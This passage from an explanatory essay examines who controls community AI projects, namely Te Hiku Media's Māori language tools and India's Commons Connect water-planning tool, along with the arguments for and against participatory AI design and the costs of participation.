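Other organisations have accepted similar terms. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that a New Zealand government lab adopted the licence, with Te Hiku's permission, as its default for Māori cultural content. In 2024 the national broadcaster RNZ agreed to collaborate with Te Hiku on language tools. The conditions in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* prohibit profiting from access to the recordings or reusing them beyond what the parties agreed. They also provide for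 a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names that have fallen out of use.

Te Hiku's licence binds only the people who use its tools and data, so it can't stop a company from developing Māori speech technology with somebody else. Tukaki's *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (July 2026) reports that Google worked with the Māori Language Commission, a public body, to improve how its maps pronounce place names. Nothing suggests that this breaches Te Hiku's terms, but it shows that even a well-organised community may control only one of several ways that AI for its language gets developed.

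### Who runs Commons Connect?

Commons Connect helps villages in India to plan and request wells, farm ponds and small dams. Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026), in *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*, studied its pilots in 2025. The process has four steps:

1. Data scientists at a non-profit in Delhi use machine learning on satellite and environmental data to map water, crops and changes in the landscape.
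2. "Landscape stewards", who are usually young people from the area, visit each settlement. Residents tell them which wells need repair, who can use them, and the caste and income of nearby households.
3. Villagers discuss the combined map and agree on what to request.
4. The tool turns their requests into a report for the village council. The panchayat, the local government for a group of villages, then considers it.

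At the time of the study, most of the money for such works came from a national scheme that guaranteed paid work to rural households.

The people behind the tool say that it began from a need. A staff member at one of the non-profit's partner charities recalled, "it was not about which app to make". They had noticed that money reached villages very unevenly and wanted to know why. Staff also described meetings that never took place, or that local elites dominated. This account is believable, but it comes from the tool's makers and their partners, in hindsight. The non-profit exists to develop participatory technologies, so it was likely to answer with one. Whatever the tool's origins, residents of the pilot villages encountered Commons Connect as a finished system. The non-profit decided what the software did, although residents could choose what to ask the government for.

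Some people did gain from it. Stewards learned to read maps and prepare project reports, which experts used to do. Lower-caste families often lived too far from the village meeting to attend, or hesitated to speak there. Now someone came to their settlement to consult them. The maps also made inequality easier to discuss. One steward described comparing two wells for the most marginalised castes and tribes with ten for other disadvantaged castes, and asking how to even out the numbers. Farmers with too little land for a private well could show how many households relied on a shared one.

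Villagers could also overrule the AI. A steward said the map differed from conditions on the ground by 10% to 20%, and that where it did, "we take the suggestion of the villager". Staff told people to test the data instead of trusting it, and one staff member insisted that a technical reason was not enough to reject a request.

Ganapathy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the poorest villagers got more wells. Of the 58 people in the study, 33 were staff or stewards. The other 25 were villagers who spoke in group discussions with charity staff present, where it is harder to complain about the charity's project. Much of the benefit may also have come from the visits rather than the software. Development workers have long used similar mapping exercises without AI, so a fair test would send stewards to some villages with Commons Connect and to others with paper maps, then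 compare which households received wells.

The pilots also had practical problems. The software was available in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Kannada, but the final report came only in English, which many of the people it was meant to represent couldn't read. Rainfall graphs confused stewards until staff redrew and explained them. The stewards were better educated than most of their neighbours, and Ganapathy and colleagues warn that other villagers could end up mainly supplying data. Nobody had settled who would own that data, although it included households' caste and income.

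### Is participation worth what it costs?

All this takes time and money, and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that participation in designing AI is worth it. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2022), which *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) summarises and answers, he argues that participation is slow and expensive and may lead to less well-informed decisions. He accepts these drawbacks where something coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or involves them in a system of cooperation. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions, because it coerces people only in areas that were already coercive, such as the courts; its wide effects come from the underlying structure of society; and it creates no new systems of cooperation. He supports democratic control of AI, but would pursue it through public deliberation and better democratic institutions.

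The rent software shows why this view is appealing. The housing association could evict tenants long before it had a model, so they might gain more from seats on its board or a stronger tenancy law than from workshops about risk scores.

Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that participation is expensive and that representatives can stand in for everyone else. But they argue that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because nobody can opt out once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They also argue that a system's effects can't be separated from those of society, because developers build values into the system when they decide, for example, what counts as fair.

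The point about values is persuasive. In the hospital case, developers chose to predict spending, which did harm that a different target would have reduced. The argument about opting out is weaker, because people can't opt out of the electricity grid either, and few want to help design it. That argument supports some kind of public control, but not necessarily participation in design.

The cost per tenant also depends on scale. Suppose the association pays a panel of 12 tenants $20 an hour for 30 hours each to work on the rent software, or $7,200 in total. If the software scores 200 tenants, the panel costs $36 per tenant. If it scores 20,000, the cost falls to 36 cents, and it is hard to argue that this is too expensive. But each panellist then represents almost 1,700 tenants instead of about 17. For large systems, whether a panel can represent so many people is a more serious worry than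 cost.

Maas and Moreno Inglés defend participation but think its current form is flawed. They compare a developer who consults people voluntarily to a benevolent dictator, who may treat subjects well today but can stop tomorrow. The European Union's AI Act does little to change this, because its recitals mention involving the people affected only "when relevant" or "where appropriate". Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore propose a legal duty to include an independent person or body in the design process, who would advise on whom to invite and check what happened to participants' input. Developers would have to disclose how they used that input, and participants could contest the result.

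Such a duty would make it harder to ignore people. But if it applied only once a developer had begun designing an AI system, it would legally require participation that starts from a tool. Maas and Moreno Inglés recognise that real control includes the power to refuse a system, so the law would also need to cover the earlier decision to build or buy one.

Maas and Moreno Inglés also want to change who owns AI. One model is the platform cooperative, an online service that its workers or users own. Another, from the political theorist James Muldoon, would place digital assets under local, regional, national or global ownership, at the smallest level that works. They admit that nobody has a clear plan for making this change.

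### Who is allowed to change the technology?

Owning a system is of limited use to a community that still needs an engineer's permission to change it. In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) argue that existing models of participation keep communities dependent on technologists in this way. They draw on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who objected to teaching in which the teacher deposits knowledge and students store it. He wanted teachers and students to examine the students' situation together and act on it.

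Mitra and colleagues see the same division between technologists and users. They define users by their need for somebody's approval to change a technology, not by a lack of skill. Participatory design usually ends when the design is fixed. Metadesign, an older approach they consider closest to their own, deliberately leaves systems unfinished so that users can keep adapting them, but professionals remain responsible for good design. In what Mitra and colleagues call Freirean design, communities would take over technology and rebuild it for their own purposes. Technologists would open up the system and raise questions about its risks, but would no longer have the final say.

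Commons Connect meets this standard only in part. Villagers can reject what the map shows, but few could change how the software makes the map, even though the underlying platform is open source. Te Hiku comes closer, since it uses its own knowledge of the language and decides what to build next.

The criticism of participatory design is too sweeping, because Scandinavian unions used it to strengthen their bargaining power. Freirean design also remains a proposal. Mitra and colleagues developed it for search engines, chatbots and similar services, and they offer design problems to start discussion, not results from a community that has tried it. They chose the opening problems, which are about platforms, and leave communities to raise others about how people experience information. The method is meant to end technologists' control, but it still seems to need technologists to start it.

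### Keeping control once you have it

The three cases divided up the decisions differently:

| | Not-Equal's panel | Te Hiku Media | Commons Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Research teams, within the network's theme | Te Hiku | The non-profit and its partners |
| Who decided what to build? | Research teams, if they won a grant | Te Hiku, with a technical partner | The non-profit for the software, villagers for the wells they requested |
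| Who controls the data? | The panel had no role in this | Te Hiku or whoever submitted a recording | Unsettled |
| Where did the money come from? | A British research council | Largely the New Zealand government | An Indian government scheme, for the wells and ponds |

All three relied on public money, which a government can withdraw. Papa Reo's seven years are over or nearly over, and it is unclear who will pay for the platform afterwards. Te Hiku has other income, including up to NZ$850,000 for regional news from the public broadcasting funder, as listed in Te Māngai Pāho's *News current affairs reo first tikanga led and Māori based*. MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* also describes a government-funded Te Hiku project to analyse climate knowledge in Māori and English. But these grants pay for news and new research, and the older tools still need maintenance.

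Broadcasting money isn't secure either. In March 2026 a politician warned that cuts of 25% to 30% would close some tribal radio stations (Te Ao Māori News, *Pressure mounts over proposed Māori media funding cuts as government defends position*, 2026). Two months later Potaka announced government funding of NZ$48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting in *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori* (2026). A broadcaster that has to follow each budget this closely can't easily promise other communities that its speech platform will still be running in ten years.

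Control also creates work. The 12 tenants on the rent panel would give 360 hours in total. If nobody paid them, the accounts would leave out the $7,200, but the tenants would still spend their evenings on the panel. Success adds more work. Te Hiku Media gets so many requests for help that it has to set priorities, and in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* it puts Indigenous communities and their supporters first. A group that takes over a system should therefore budget for paid staff, as a company would.

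Some members of a community may also be better off without community control. If a tenants' committee held the association's payment records, its members would know which neighbours were behind with the rent. A tenant might rather leave that information with a landlord she dislikes than share it with a neighbour. The caste and income records in Commons Connect carry a similar risk, especially in villages where a few families already dominate the council. The tenants' committee could reduce the risk by setting rules for how others use the records without being able to look up individuals itself, and by letting any tenant complain to someone outside the building.

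Reliance on outside suppliers is harder to avoid. The villages using Commons Connect need data scientists in Delhi to update the maps. A community that builds on a company's foundation model is limited by the participatory ceiling. It is also exposed to price increases unless it can run an open model itself.

These arrangements might not transfer well to a system like ChatGPT. Te Hiku answers to five tribes with a shared interest in their language, and a village can meet to argue about a well. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that giving power to the people affected is much harder when a system has global reach. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users share no council or language, and many people it affects never use it. Parts of the approach could still be useful at that scale. For example, a language community could license its recordings to a large company on Te Hiku's terms, with a ban on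 surveillance and a right to withdraw the recordings. But once the company had trained a model on them, withdrawing them would not remove what the model had learned.
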